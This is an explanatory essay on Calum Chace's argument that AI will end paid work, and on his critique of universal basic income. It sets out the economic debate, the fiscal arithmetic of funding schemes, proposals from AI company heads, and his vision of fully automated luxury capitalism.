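# Calum Chace on universal basic income and planning for automation

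## Why does Calum Chace expect paid work to end?

Calum Chace is a British writer and speaker on artificial intelligence who argues that machines will eventually do nearly everything people are now paid to do. According to his biography at London Futurists, the podcast he presents with the futurist David Wood, he studied philosophy, politics and economics at Oxford, then spent 30 years in journalism and business, working as a marketer, a strategy consultant and a chief executive. He wrote *Surviving AI* (2015), about superintelligence, meaning machine intelligence far beyond the human level, and *The Economic Singularity* (2016), about jobs. Both books are in their third editions. He also co-founded Conscium, a company that verifies the behaviour of AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on their own.

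Technological unemployment is a lasting loss of paid work because machines do it better or more cheaply. A weaver who loses one job to a machine and finds another within the year does not count. Universal basic income (UBI) is a regular cash payment to everyone, without conditions, at a level that covers basic needs. Chace regards it as a partial answer at best. The economic singularity is his own term for the point at which there are no longer paid jobs for the great majority of people, so that society needs a new economic system. He took the word "singularity" from mathematics, where it means a point at which the normal rules stop working, as Chace (2025) explained in *Forbes*. Under his prediction, people would still cook, raise children and pursue hobbies, but nobody would pay them for it.

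### The argument

The case changed little between Chace (2016), in *The Economic Singularity*, a short summary of the book of that name, and *the economic singularity discussion paper and questions*, which appeared on his website in mid-2026. It has roughly five steps:

1. Until recently automation was mostly mechanisation. Machines replaced muscle, and people moved into work that used their minds.
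2. AI replaces cognitive work too.
3. Machines are getting better at paid tasks very quickly, and humans are hardly getting better at all.
4. Unless people stop improving AI, or machine intelligence runs into some inherent limit (a "silicon ceiling"), there will come a time when machines can do every paid task cheaper, better and faster than a person.
5. Automation will go on creating wealth, and wealth will go on creating new jobs, but from that time machines will do the new jobs as well.

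Most of the dispute is about the fourth step, which has no date. The economist Robin Hanson raised this objection in a review of the book, arguing that premises like Chace's could have been true for centuries, and that exponential progress is compatible with slow, steady job displacement and with centuries still to go. He added that Chace's main evidence was a run of impressive demonstrations, as in every earlier automation scare. He offered $5,000 against $100 that machines would not have full human-level common sense within a decade. He would probably have won, because the 2026 discussion paper still names common sense as the thing AI lacks. His remark about demonstrations looks weaker now, because the same paper lists legal analysis, software engineering and scientific research among the things AI systems do.

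Another objection to the fourth step is that only humans can offer certain things, usually creativity or empathy. Chace answered in 2016 that few people are especially creative in their daily jobs, that creativity means combining ideas in new ways and needs no consciousness, and that machines can fake empathy well enough for many purposes. His example was Paro, a robot baby seal that many patients adore. His answer seems to me stronger on creativity than on care. If a patient wants care from a human in particular, a better or cheaper machine does not provide it. But such preferences may not create jobs for more than a small part of the population.

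### Peak horse and the lump of labour

Chace's favourite illustration is the horse, the one exception he sees to the rule that automation has never caused lasting unemployment. He writes in *Forbes* that 22 million horses worked in the United States in 1915, the year of "peak horse", and that the country has two million today. (Other estimates of the present number run to about seven million, which would still be a very large fall.) Horses had only their muscle to offer, so once engines supplied muscle more cheaply they had no other work to move into, whereas people displaced by engines could still do work that required thinking. If AI replaces human thinking as engines replaced horses' muscle, there may also be a "peak human".

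The standard objection from economists is that new jobs keep appearing because human wants have no obvious limit. When a machine makes production cheaper, customers have money left to spend on other things, and making those things creates work. On this view, it is a fallacy to suppose that an economy contains a fixed amount of work, so that whatever a machine takes over leaves less for people. Chace called this the Luddite fallacy in 2016 and the lump-of-labour fallacy in 2025.

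Chace accepts almost all of this, including the claim about the past, but he replies that nothing in it requires the new jobs to go to humans. An article from the World Economic Forum (2015) made the same point using horses. If cheaper goods always created enough new demand to re-employ whoever the machines displaced, they should also have created enough to keep horses in work, which they did not.

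For a long time, however, the history of the horse supported the economists, as *Learning (more) from horse employment history* describes. A horse towing a barge can pull about 50 times the weight it can pull in a cart, so some observers of the English canals expected demand for horses to shrink. It held steady or grew, because cheap transport led people to move far more goods. Railways then wiped out the long-distance coach (between Liverpool and Manchester, 29 daily services became one within about three years), yet the number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901, because goods arriving by rail had to be carted to their destinations. Anyone who predicted the end of the horse before 1900 was wrong, for the reasons economics textbooks give. Then tractors and motor vehicles improved until they could do nearly all of a horse's jobs, and by 1960 the US horse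 population was 85% below its peak.

Unlimited demand for goods does not by itself imply any demand for human labour, because employers will hire a person only if that person adds more than he or she costs. Some economists reply with comparative advantage, the principle that a worker who is worse at everything should still do the task at which he or she is least bad. The essay's worked example shows when this principle fails to keep a worker employed. Suppose a horse can plough one acre a day or haul 5 ton-miles (a ton-mile is one ton carried one mile), while a tractor can plough 5 acres or haul 50 ton-miles. To plough an acre, the horse gives up 5 ton-miles of haulage and the tractor gives up 10, so the horse has the comparative advantage in ploughing. A farmer with three acres to plough should give one to the horse, which frees the tractor to haul an extra 10 ton-miles. But if those 10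 ton-miles earn less than the horse's daily keep, which corresponds to the wage a person needs to live on, the farmer does better without the horse, despite its comparative advantage.

Cheaper goods would lower that threshold, as cheaper hay did for horses, so the result depends on whether wages or the threshold falls faster. The essay's author offers a toy model in a comment. Let output be Y = H·L^a·K^(1−a) + R·M, where L is human labour, K the equipment people work with, M fully automated equipment, and H and R the productivity of the human and the automated side. Investors put their capital wherever it earns most, so as R rises they give each worker less equipment, which reduces what the worker produces. In this model the wage avoids falling only if H grows at least (1−a) times as fast as R, and economists usually put 1−a at about a third. If automated productivity grew by 10% a year,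 human-side productivity would need to grow by about 3.3%. If human-side productivity grew by only 2%, the wage would fall by roughly 2% a year.

The model supports Chace's claim that nothing in economics guarantees human wages. It also shows that wages need not collapse if tools that help people improve fast enough alongside tools that replace them. The economists' case is strong while automation is partial, as it has been in every past case, and Chace's is strong if a machine can do anything a person can do for less than the person needs to live on. He has said less about how wages would behave before machines reach that point.

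One of Chace's supporting claims is weaker than he thinks. In 2016 he wrote that 90% of working Americans do jobs that already existed in 1900, and concluded that economies create few new kinds of work. He may be right, but if the figure is accurate, it also means that old occupations absorbed an enormous growth in the workforce through a century of automation, as the economists would have predicted.

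### Five misapprehensions and a date

In the *Forbes* article of 28 September 2025 Chace organised the subject around five common misapprehensions, all beginning with A:

- Automation: that AI cannot cause technological unemployment, because earlier machines did not.
- Aims: that life without a job would lack meaning.
- Awesome: that the economic singularity would therefore be a bad thing.
- Abundance: that UBI answers the question of income, which Chace considers the real difficulty. He looks instead to an economy of nearly free goods under private ownership, his "fully automated luxury capitalism".
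- Avalanche: that jobs will disappear one profession at a time while unemployment climbs gradually.

The last item is the most surprising, because in it Chace uses the lump-of-labour argument himself. He reasons that as long as there are jobs only humans can do, growing demand will create enough of them for almost everyone, though people will have to change jobs faster and faster. Once machines learn to do those jobs too, he expects the economy to go from full employment to full unemployment very quickly.

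This assumes that people can keep moving, which is not at all clear. In *Workforce in motion*, a report from the consultancy McKinsey, Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) estimate that the US economy could create more jobs over the next decade than automation replaces, which agrees with Chace's view of the period before the avalanche. But they estimate that some 11 million workers may have to leave declining occupations, and that only about one in seven of them could do so with little or no retraining. If jobs change faster than people can retrain, unemployment should start to rise well before the last human-only job has gone.

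In *Two Singularities*, Chace (2015) thought that automation was not yet destroying many jobs but would do so "in the coming three decades", or by about 2045. In 2025 he called 2040 "a very reasonable possibility". The heads of the leading AI companies had suggested it could happen this decade, but he thought that was too soon because human inertia slows the adoption of new machines. According to the description of a May 2026 interview, Future Around & Find Out's *What's Our Plan If AI Really Does Take All the Jobs?* (2026), he regards full automation as inevitable and fast approaching. The discussion paper of that summer suggests "sometime in the 2030s" and sets its illustrative scenario in 2033. These statements are consistent, since 2033 and 2040 both fall within the original three decades, but the expected date has moved earlier over the years.

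### The labour market in late 2026

Chace does not expect employment figures to show much yet. The discussion paper acknowledges that the largest economies are close to full employment and that no data support the thesis, because the transition has not begun. It compares this to the lack of data on international air travel in 1908. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks low unemployment refutes the thesis, but it also means that Chace cannot cite ordinary labour statistics as support. He looks for warnings elsewhere, for instance in the spread of self-driving vehicles.

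*What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027* (Carbonaro, 2026) reports that US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, down from 4.5% a year earlier, although employers shed 6,000 jobs that month. The rate is low partly because people left the workforce, which shrank by a million over the year. Economists quoted in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) interpreted the figures differently. Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics thought the economy was at or near full employment and had run out of people to hire, while Heather Long of Navy Federal Credit Union described a "low hire, low fire" market in which inflation was wiping out wage gains.

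The US has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend would predict, according to *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, published in November 2026 by the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by the former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo. Irwin and Brown (2026) reported in *1m+ missing jobs* that white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The shortfall in white-collar jobs came from employers not hiring, rather than from layoffs.

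The size of the gap depends a good deal on the method. The 1.5 million figure comes from extending the 2005 to 2019 trend. Levanon, in *Three Million Missing Jobs*, extended the faster growth of 2015 to 2019 and got about 3 million for finance, information, and professional and business services. AI is also not the only possible cause. The Burning Glass and RAISE US researchers themselves mention higher interest rates and the reversal of the pandemic hiring spree. Output in these industries has kept growing while their employment falls, according to the Burning Glass Institute's *Axios Macro* (2026). Automation would produce this pattern, but so would firms laying off people they never needed.

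Evidence about young workers points more directly to AI. The US Census Bureau working paper *Graduating into Disruption* (2026) found that new graduates in the most AI-exposed subjects saw an initial fall of 5 percentage points in employment and 13% in earnings, partly because they ended up in lower-paying sectors. But comparisons by exposure are hard to interpret because the jobs most exposed to AI are mostly jobs that people can do from home. In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) found a rank correlation of 0.77 between the two. They examined 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. When they analysed them separately, high exposure to generative AI and high exposure to remote work each predicted a fall of around 5 percentage points in the junior share of new hires. When they included both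 in the same model, the remote-work effect remained but the AI effect shrank sharply, often becoming statistically indistinguishable from zero. They suggest that firms with remote staff prefer experienced people because juniors are harder to supervise and slower to learn at a distance. They do not rule out large effects of AI. Their data end in 2025 and compare junior with senior hiring, so the study does not settle whether AI has reduced the total number of white-collar jobs.

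## What does Chace think is wrong with universal basic income?

Chace shares the starting point of UBI's supporters. If machines make half or more of the population unemployable, society will have to separate income from jobs and give money to people who cannot earn it. He does not expect politics to prevent this for long, even in the United States. In 2015 Chace observed that Martin Ford, the author of *The Rise of the Robots*, seemed daunted by American hostility to anything resembling socialism. Chace thought Americans would accept UBI quickly once nobody could deny that most of them were going to be unemployable. Some politicians are considering it much sooner. Fortune (2026) reported that the British investment minister, Jason Stockwood, had said the government was weighing a UBI for workers in industries that AI threatens. (A payment to those workers alone would not, strictly speaking,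 be universal.)

Chace objects to the kind of payment UBI would be. In the 2015 essay he wrote that "we will need more than UBI", and two years later he explained why.

### One word out of three

In *What's wrong with UBI?* (April 2017), Chace considered each word of the name and objected to "universal" and "basic" but accepted "income". He imagined a society in which automation has left 40% of people unable to find paid work. He thought the other 60% would not let them starve, if only because so many angry and desperate people would endanger everyone else. The open question was what form the support should take.

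Chace had some sympathy with the reasons for making basic income universal. Many people never claim means-tested benefits because the forms are too complicated, they feel ashamed, or they haven't heard of the benefit. A payment to everyone avoids these problems. But in his scenario most people still earn a living, and he thought that sending money to all of them, including Rupert Murdoch and Bill Gates, would waste far more than better take-up could justify.

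The word "basic" troubled him more, because it can only mean an extremely modest income. He did not believe that people who were unemployable for life would be content with that, or that a society full of them would be stable. Many supporters of UBI picture recipients adding to the payment with work they enjoy. Chace agreed that people would keep working, as painters, athletes, explorers or builders, but thought nobody would pay them for it. This is his best objection, because it shows how the value of a basic income depends on the availability of paid work. Even a small payment may be worth having today as something to fall back on between jobs, but if there were no jobs, it would be the recipient's whole income for life.

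Chace suggested a "Progressive Comfortable Income" instead of UBI. It would go only to those who need it and would be large enough for a rich and satisfying life. He ended the article by saying that all we had to do now was work out how to pay for it.

The article drew 100,000 views and some 430 comments on LinkedIn. A week later Chace replied to the comments in a second post, where he described his alternative as only semi-serious. Some readers had called UBI communism. He answered that it leaves factories and companies in private hands, although it needs sharply higher taxes, which can damage enterprise unless goods become far cheaper. When asked how we could afford UBI, a leading advocate had replied by asking how we could afford not to have it. Chace was astonished that anyone considered this an answer.

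### Kay's arithmetic

Chace relied on the economist John Kay for the claim that UBI is unaffordable today. In *Simple Arithmetic Shows Why Basic Income Schemes Cannot Work*, Kay (2016) asked readers to choose what proportion of average income a basic income should provide. He thought 30% was stingy and 50% more reasonable. The payments absorb whatever share of national income is chosen, and the government still has to pay for schools, hospitals, defence and transport. So either the basic income must be "impossibly low" or the spending must be "impossibly high".

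Kay put this into a formula in *The Basics of Basic Income* (2017), following the economist James Tobin:

t = x + 25

Here x is the basic income as a percentage of GDP per head, 25 is roughly the percentage of GDP that governments spend on everything other than welfare, and t is the average tax rate needed. The British Green Party's 2015 proposal came to 14% of GDP per head, which implies an average tax rate of about 40%, compared with an actual tax take of about 33%. The proposal that Swiss voters rejected in 2016 came to 37%, which implies 62%. Kay assumed that nobody would work less or move away in response, but Chace thought that many of the rich would leave any country that tried a basic income. According to Slashdot's *Tech CEOs Call for a Universal Basic Income*, the economist Jesse Rothstein calculated more recently that paying every American adult $12,000 a year would nearly double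 the federal government's need for tax revenue.

Kay explicitly set aside the prospect of mass automation, as Chace acknowledged. How far his arithmetic applies to an automated economy depends on what "comfortable" means. If the payment is 60% of today's GDP per head, t is 85%. If automation tripled output per head, the same payment would be only 20% of GDP per head, and t would fall to 45%, provided other public spending stayed at a quarter of GDP. But if people judge their comfort by what those around them have, the payment would have to stay at 60% of GDP per head however rich the country became. The 2017 article leaves the meaning of "comfortable" open.

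Kay's work also points to a problem with Chace's own alternative, a payment "to those who need it", because somebody has to decide who qualifies. Kay found that between a quarter and a third of workers in the six countries he examined were part-time or self-employed, and he concluded that the only practical way to define full-time employment is by the income it brings. A scheme that adjusts for age, disability, housing and earnings looks much like the welfare system most countries already have.

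### Paying everyone or only the jobless

If u is the share of adults without jobs, paying everyone costs 1/u times as much as paying the same amount to only the jobless. In Chace's scenario u is 40%, so the universal payment costs 2.5 times as much. At 90% it costs only 1.11 times as much, and at 100% the two cost the same. His objection to universality therefore applies mainly to the transition, and he partly concedes this in the second post, where he objects to paying the "initially large number" of people who still have work.

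Even during the transition, this comparison overstates the waste because it counts what the government pays out but ignores what it takes back. Suppose, for example, that there are 100 adults, each worker earns €4,000 a month, the payment is €1,500, and a flat tax on wages funds only that payment.

| Jobless share (u) | Gross cost of paying everyone, as a multiple of paying only the jobless | Tax on wages if only the jobless are paid | Tax on wages if everyone is paid |
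|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 4% | 42% |
| 40% | 2.5 | 25% | 62.5% |
| 60% | 1.67 | 56% | 94% |
| 90% | 1.11 | 338% | 375% |

At 40%, a worker under the targeted scheme pays €1,000 in tax and keeps €3,000. Under the universal scheme, the worker pays €2,500 in tax and receives €1,500, which also leaves €3,000. The universal scheme's gross cost is 2.5 times as high, but each person ends up with the same amount of money under either scheme.

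Several of Chace's readers had made this point, saying that tax would recover the payments to the wealthy. He replied that a government would recover only part of the money unless it set the marginal tax rate (the rate on the last euro earned) at 100%. This is wrong, because the government can recover the payment by taxing everything else a worker earns, and in the example a rate of 62.5% recovers all of it. His criticism of the process as a "merry-go-round" is stronger. A worker who earns an extra €100 keeps €75 under the targeted scheme but only €37.50 under the universal one, and so has less reason to work longer hours. Targeted payments cause a similar problem for people on lower incomes, who in effect pay a high tax on extra earnings when they lose benefits as their earnings rise.

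In a 2025 interview Chace used the phrase "universal generous income" for an income well above subsistence for people without jobs. The phrase still leaves out "basic", but it restores "universal", which he had struck out in 2017. A universal payment makes sense if nearly everybody is jobless. A generous one, however, is harder to fund. If the payment in the example rose to €3,000 while 40% were jobless, even the targeted scheme would take half of all wages. Workers would keep €2,000, less than the €3,000 paid to the jobless, so nobody would have a financial reason to work. Wages cannot fund a generous income on that scale, so the money would have to come from somewhere else.

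### Thorpe's reply

One of the fuller defences of UBI against Chace came from inside his own circle. Simon Thorpe (2020), in *Universal Basic Income and the Economic Singularity*, presented it to the Economic Singularity Club, a London think tank that Chace had set up. Thorpe proposed giving every adult in France €600 a month and taxing all other income, whatever its source, at a flat 30%. A person breaks even when the tax equals the payment:

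0.30 × income = €600, so income = €2,000 a month

According to his simulations, 61% of French people earned less than this and would gain, and tax from the other 39% would cover the whole cost. Each extra 10 percentage points of tax would add €200 to the payment, so a 50% tax would fund a payment of €1,000.

His answer on millionaires is better than Chace's complaint about them. Someone earning €100,000 a month would pay €30,000 in tax and get €600 back, which is the same as paying no tax on the first €2,000. Most people consider a tax-free allowance ordinary, even though the rich receive it too.

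The claim that the scheme is affordable is less convincing. All the money from the 30% tax is paid out as basic income, so other taxes have to fund schools and hospitals. Thorpe also ran a more generous version on a public simulator, with €920 for each adult and half that for each child, costing €645 billion a year. It balanced, but he had merged existing benefits into the payment, the largest being €219 billion of state pensions, and anyone whose state pension exceeded €920 would presumably lose money.

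Thorpe also doesn't answer the objection to "basic". He thought a modest UBI would let people choose a low-consumption life, perhaps by moving to the countryside and growing their own food. Some people would be glad to do that, but Chace is concerned with those who have no other option.

### When wages disappear

Thorpe's scheme needs taxable income to average €2,000 a month per adult. Suppose wages make up 70% of this and vanish with nothing in their place. The average falls to €600, the 30% tax pays for only €180 a month, and restoring the original payment would take a 100% tax. This worst case is unlikely, because the machines would still be producing goods and much of what employers had paid in wages would become profit. Thorpe's tax would also apply to dividends, so it would cover this profit as long as owners received it as income in France.

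Existing tax systems are less well prepared. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) warn that AI may reduce revenue from labour taxes just when redistribution is most needed. About three-quarters of US federal tax revenue comes from labour, according to figures from their paper cited in Global Government Forum's *AI's displacement of workers necessitates 'ambitious fiscal innovation'*.

The size of the loss depends on how heavily a country taxes labour compared with capital. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) sets this out in an equation for the government's deficit before interest payments, b, as a share of the economy:

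b = s_E − τ_L·s_L − τ_K·(1 − s_L) − τ_c·(1 − s_E) − τ̃

When income moves from labour to capital, the deficit grows if capital is taxed at a lower rate. With illustrative tax rates of 35% on labour and 20% on capital, a fall in labour's share of income from 60% to 10% would cost the government 7.5% of GDP. That loss is serious but much smaller than the cost of the new payments, which would be 37% of GDP at the level of the Swiss proposal. Automation might offset some of the increase in the deficit by making public services cheaper to provide.

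Growth would help too. Marginal Revolution's *How Much Redistribution Will AI Require?* (2026) gives the example of AI raising growth in output per head from 2% to 5% a year. After ten years the economy would be about 34% larger than otherwise, so labour's share could fall from 60% to about 45% before workers as a group earned any less. This is a good answer to moderate automation but not to Chace, because if labour's share fell to 5%, the economy would have to be 12 times as large as otherwise to keep total wages from falling.

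All of this assumes that the government can tax the profits. Chace had doubts about that in 2017, when he discussed a scenario he called "Generous Google", in which a handful of technology companies produce most of the world's GDP and agree to fund a global UBI. He objected that competitors usually erode exceptional profits, and that regulators go after the companies which avoid competition. Price and Suresh (2026), in *Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor*, take up the same uncertainty by modelling both AI sold at monopoly prices and AI sold at cost. They find US federal revenue highly vulnerable when AI displaces workers. If AI companies sell at cost, customers receive the gain as lower prices, and there is little extra profit to tax. (Lower prices would also make any given payment go further, which is the route Chace prefers.)

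Profits can also end up in another country. Windfall Trust's *When AI Grows the Economy but Shrinks the Tax Base* simulates an average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, in six scenarios. Tax revenue over ten years ranges from roughly flat to 15% lower, and the government's finances are worse once it supports displaced workers. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) finds that the government can afford a safety net only if it taxes the profits of AI companies, including what foreign firms such as OpenAI and Anthropic earn in Britain and book elsewhere. When the simulated government relies on income tax alone, its net worth settles at a low level. With a digital levy and a withholding tax, it can pay for the benefits and build a public fund worth more than twice annual output.

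Chace has continued to ask about funding. In 2026 he and Wood interviewed Oliver Ritchie on London Futurists about Ritchie's paper *The Fiscal Challenge of Advanced AI* and a shorter companion piece on whether governments can afford to support displaced workers. Ritchie made policy at the British Treasury for over six years before joining the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies. In his newsletter, *Return on Intelligence*, Ritchie argues that displaced workers need something better than UBI or retraining. He also warns that in a crisis officials and ministers tend to adopt the best idea already available. UBI is the obvious candidate, and a government that adopted it in a hurry would probably choose the basic version.

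### Musk, Amodei and Altman

Three heads of AI companies have made proposals that meet different parts of Chace's criticism. According to *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders* (Knight, 2026), Elon Musk promises a "universal high income" in a world without poverty, where nobody needs to save. This deals with Chace's objection to "basic", and the phrase is almost the same as his "universal generous income". But Musk has said little about how it would work, and the phrase itself doesn't indicate who would pay.

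Dario Amodei of Anthropic is more specific about funding. If AI permanently reduces the demand for labour, he expects that a significant fraction of the workforce will need long-term income support, possibly a UBI, and he suggests paying for it with taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher capital gains tax. *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI firms to Fund Universal Income* (Hogg, 2026) reports that he also wants tax incentives for employers who avoid layoffs, and wage insurance for people who have to take a lower-paid job. His taxes would not shrink as wages fall, so they address the main weakness in the funding. But they still face the Generous Google problem, since competition may reduce the profits and companies may book them abroad. He does not say whether the income would be more than basic.

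Sam Altman of OpenAI used to champion UBI but, as Knight reports, no longer thinks fixed cash payments are enough by themselves. He now favours giving the public a stake in AI, through a public wealth fund or "universal basic compute", a share of computing power for each person. A stake pays more as AI profits grow, so the income from it could rise well above a basic income. It would also make everyone an owner, which is relevant to Chace's fear of a small owning class living apart from the rest. Altman's plan is universal, but that matters little once most people are jobless. However, the stake would have to be large. If profits made up 80% of GDP after automation, a public fund would have to own a quarter of all the capital in the economy, and pay out everything it earned, to give everyone 20% of GDP per head. The government would first have to buy that quarter, tax it away or persuade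 its owners to give it up.

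## What would replace wages, and what would people do without jobs?

Chace's own solution depends on the things people buy becoming cheap, so that a generous income costs less to provide. In 2016 he thought that society would probably need a new economy and that nobody had started sketching one. By 2025 he had a rough sketch, his fully automated luxury capitalism. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *From Peak Horse to Peak Human*, he said the details were so hard that somebody should lock a load of economists in a room until they had worked them out.

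### Fully automated luxury capitalism

Chace estimates that human labour makes up between a third and a half of the cost of most production. He expects firms to remove that cost, use AI to run everything more efficiently, and buy energy that is almost free. Competition would then force them to pass the savings to buyers, because a firm that kept its prices high would lose customers to rivals with equally good machines. As a result, a much smaller income would buy the same standard of living. If a middle-class American life costs $60,000 a year and prices fall by 80%, it would cost $12,000, which is a very basic income at today's prices.

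Chace accepts that providing the $12,000 would require a "big tax" on the people who own the wealth, and he admits that he doesn't know how the distribution would work. He argues in London Futurist's *Post-labour economics, with David Shapiro* (2025) that the tax would not be onerous, because a good standard of living would cost so little. He calls this his "great hope" and concedes that it might sound Panglossian. He also expects much more inequality than today, but thinks it won't worry people much if everyone lives well.

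The name echoes "fully automated luxury communism", a phrase popularised by the British writer Aaron Bastani. Bastani (2020), in *Marx was a Fully Automated Luxury Communist*, describes nearly the same mechanism, which he traces to Karl Marx. Competition forces capitalists to produce as cheaply as they can, so they keep replacing workers with machines, and eventually information, labour, energy and resources become permanently cheaper. Truthdig's *So-Called Luxury Communists Envision a Post-Work Society Ahead* reports that Bastani wants common ownership of whatever society automates. Chace would leave it in private hands, because he expects state ownership to become inefficient and corrupt. The choice matters most if prices stay above costs. Common owners would receive that margin themselves, whereas under Chace's system the public would get only the part that competition or taxes took from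 the owners.

### The Star Trek economy

In the television series *Star Trek*, energy is free and machines called replicators can make almost anything, so people hardly need money. Chace imagined how a real country might develop such an economy in "The Star Trek Economy" (2017), one of the short stories he calls un-forecasts.

In Chace's story, automation takes drivers' jobs first, during the 2020s, and then jobs in call centres, shops and the junior ranks of the professions. Governments raise welfare payments just fast enough to prevent serious unrest. The left demands UBI, but politicians share Chace's objections to it and introduce the Human Elective Leisure Payment (HELP) instead. The name avoids the stigma of welfare and reflects the fact that many recipients gave up their jobs voluntarily so that people who would struggle without one could keep working.

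The government then runs short of money. More people claim HELP while the tax base shrinks, and the companies' gains in efficiency turn into lower prices rather than taxable profits. But the lower prices also allow the government to cut HELP without reducing anyone's standard of living. After a few nerve-wracking years, costs fall faster than revenue. People rent their cars, houses and even clothes, and a car journey costs so little that the rental company often doesn't bother to collect the fare. Private owners still hold the machines and server farms, but they don't exploit their position, partly because they see no need to and partly because competitors would undercut them.

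The condition for this happy ending is that the total cost of supporting the jobless falls at least as fast as public revenue. If N is the number of people on HELP, c the cost of supporting each of them, and R the revenue available, then the government needs

N × c ≤ R

Suppose the budget balances when 10% of adults are jobless. If joblessness rises to 40% while revenue falls by 30%, the cost of supporting each person, c, has to fall to 0.7/4, or 17.5%, of its original level to keep the budget balanced. Once N stops growing, c only has to keep pace with R, so the dangerous period is while people are losing their jobs. In the story, the job losses take many years. The sudden collapse in employment that Chace now expects would leave prices much less time to fall.

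The story also passes over the effect of falling prices on government revenue. If all prices halved and the economy produced no more than before, money incomes and tax receipts would roughly halve too, and the government would be no better off. It would be worse off if it had debts, since those would not shrink. Falling prices help only when machines produce so much more that a comfortable life takes a smaller share of total output. One forecast in Imagining the Digital Future's *Augmented intelligence can inspire humanity to significantly upgrade everything* is that basic income will become sustainable from the mid-2030s because the cost of living will fall while government income rises. Chace's government would have a harder task because its income would be falling.

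Another of the un-forecasts, "Abundance accelerated", describes an angrier stage of the transition, when crime is soaring and protests are violent. The government offers a higher rate of unemployment benefit to "job sacrificers", people who volunteer to give up their jobs to others. They stay in their homes, the government pays their bills and maintenance, and they get free music, films and games from a service funded by American and Chinese technology companies. The scheme doesn't reduce the number of jobless people, because someone else takes each job, and it raises the cost of supporting them. It may reduce unrest, though, because the people without jobs are more likely to have chosen it.

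Governments in the story are also negotiating with business leaders to make food, clothing, housing and transport free for the jobless. They argue that these products would keep improving because people with jobs, many very highly paid, would still buy luxury versions. That is a reasonable way to pay for innovation while there are plenty of such customers. But after the economic singularity, most of the demand for luxury versions would have to come from the owners. Even in the story, nobody has an acceptable answer to the widening gap between the jobless and the employed.

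### Scarce goods and powerful owners

Chace estimates that removing all the labour from a typical production process cuts its cost by no more than half. Goods would become nearly free only if the other costs collapsed too. Many of them could, because machines would also build the machines and process the materials. But eliminating human labour would not by itself make land or natural resources cheap, or reduce what owners can charge above cost.

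Housing is the hardest case. David Shapiro, the writer whom Chace and Wood interviewed for London Futurist, says labour makes up a third of the cost of building a house. If land accounts for half the price of a home, eliminating that labour would lower the price by only a sixth. *No Price Like Home* (Knoll, Schularick and Steger, 2017) attributes about 80% of the rise in house prices in 14 rich countries between 1950 and 2012 to land. In the United States, the prices of housing and some manufactured goods have diverged. Between 2000 and 2025 the official price index for televisions fell by more than 90% (partly because statisticians count a better picture as a price cut), while the index for rents more than doubled, rising faster than prices in general.

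In "The Star Trek Economy", property prices crash, especially in the most expensive cities. This is partly plausible, because people without jobs don't need to live near work. But cheap goods would also leave anyone with money more to spend on a good location. Chace imagines that most people who occupied the very nicest homes give up exclusive use of them, but it is hard to see why they would.

Chace is more realistic about luxuries. He told the Future of Life Institute that an Hermès handbag has prestige only because it is rare, so an economy cannot supply one to everybody. He therefore expects two economies, one that gives everybody a good standard of living by right and another in which people trade original Caravaggios, vintage Aston Martins and the work of gifted potters. This arrangement works for goods like handbags, but less well if the scarce things include a home in a safe district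 or a place at a good school.

Energy may be less of an obstacle, though Chace seems overconfident about it. He thinks solar, wind and nuclear power will make it "too cheap to meter" within decades. Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, expressed the same hope in the same words in 1954. Even with free sunlight, someone has to pay for panels, storage and power lines, and the machines would compete with households for the electricity.

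Music streaming is the closest thing today to luxury capitalism. For a small monthly fee, listeners can hear nearly every song ever recorded, which Bruenig (2021), in *What Is Lost in Post-Scarcity?*, calls essentially a post-scarcity utopia from the consumer's point of view. (He adds that public ownership, no fee and more money for middling artists would arguably make it luxury communism.) Yet Spotify's standard American subscription cost $9.99 a month from 2011 until 2023 and had risen to $11.99 by the end of 2024. After inflation, that is slightly less than in 2011, but still far more than the cost of copying a song. A rival can build equally good software but still has to pay the copyright owners. Competition among companies that sell AI products might likewise do little to lower prices if they all had to rent their models and computing power from the same few owners.

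Competition can also push prices too low for Chace's purposes. It tends to drive the price of a car journey towards the cost of providing one more journey, which may be almost nothing. But a private company that doesn't collect fares has no obvious reason to buy the next fleet of cars.

Someone with no income cannot buy even very cheap goods. Chace's podcast partner David Wood warned in *Disbelieve?*, on his blog dw2 (2024), that automation might be able to produce everything people need to flourish while most of them could not afford it. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Kill Capitalism* (Marr, 2021) gives the example of a fully automated farm that produces food far more cheaply than a farm with human workers. If its owner sells to the highest bidder, poor people may still go hungry.

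In his 2016 book, Chace seemed to think that economic pressure would force a solution. He predicted that mass unemployment would reduce demand faster than efficiency reduced prices, causing a contraction so serious that something would have to be done. Hanson, in *On Economic Singularity*, called this an error, because an economy can do fine if average demand is high and growing, even while the median person's demand falls. If Hanson is right, owners could prosper by selling to one another, and the jobless would then depend on politics for their income.

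### The gods and the useless

Chace's worst fear concerns this dependence. In 2015 he saw great danger in a world where most people get by on state handouts while a small minority owns most of the wealth and does everything of economic importance. He thought this minority would be immensely tempted to separate itself from everyone else, and that new technology would let it do so cognitively and physically as well as economically. He called the two groups "the gods and the useless", names he took from the historian Yuval Noah Harari. In *The rise of the useless class* (2017), Harari suggests that the most important economic question of the century may be what to do with superfluous people.

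If treatments that improve memory or extend life follow the same path as other goods, competition will lower their prices until everybody can have them. But the owners would get them first, and if each treatment made them better at inventing the next, their lead might grow. A few people in "The Star Trek Economy" give this warning. Lauren, the main character, thinks a split between the owners and everyone else is unlikely before the first human-level AI. Her view doesn't rule out a split after that.

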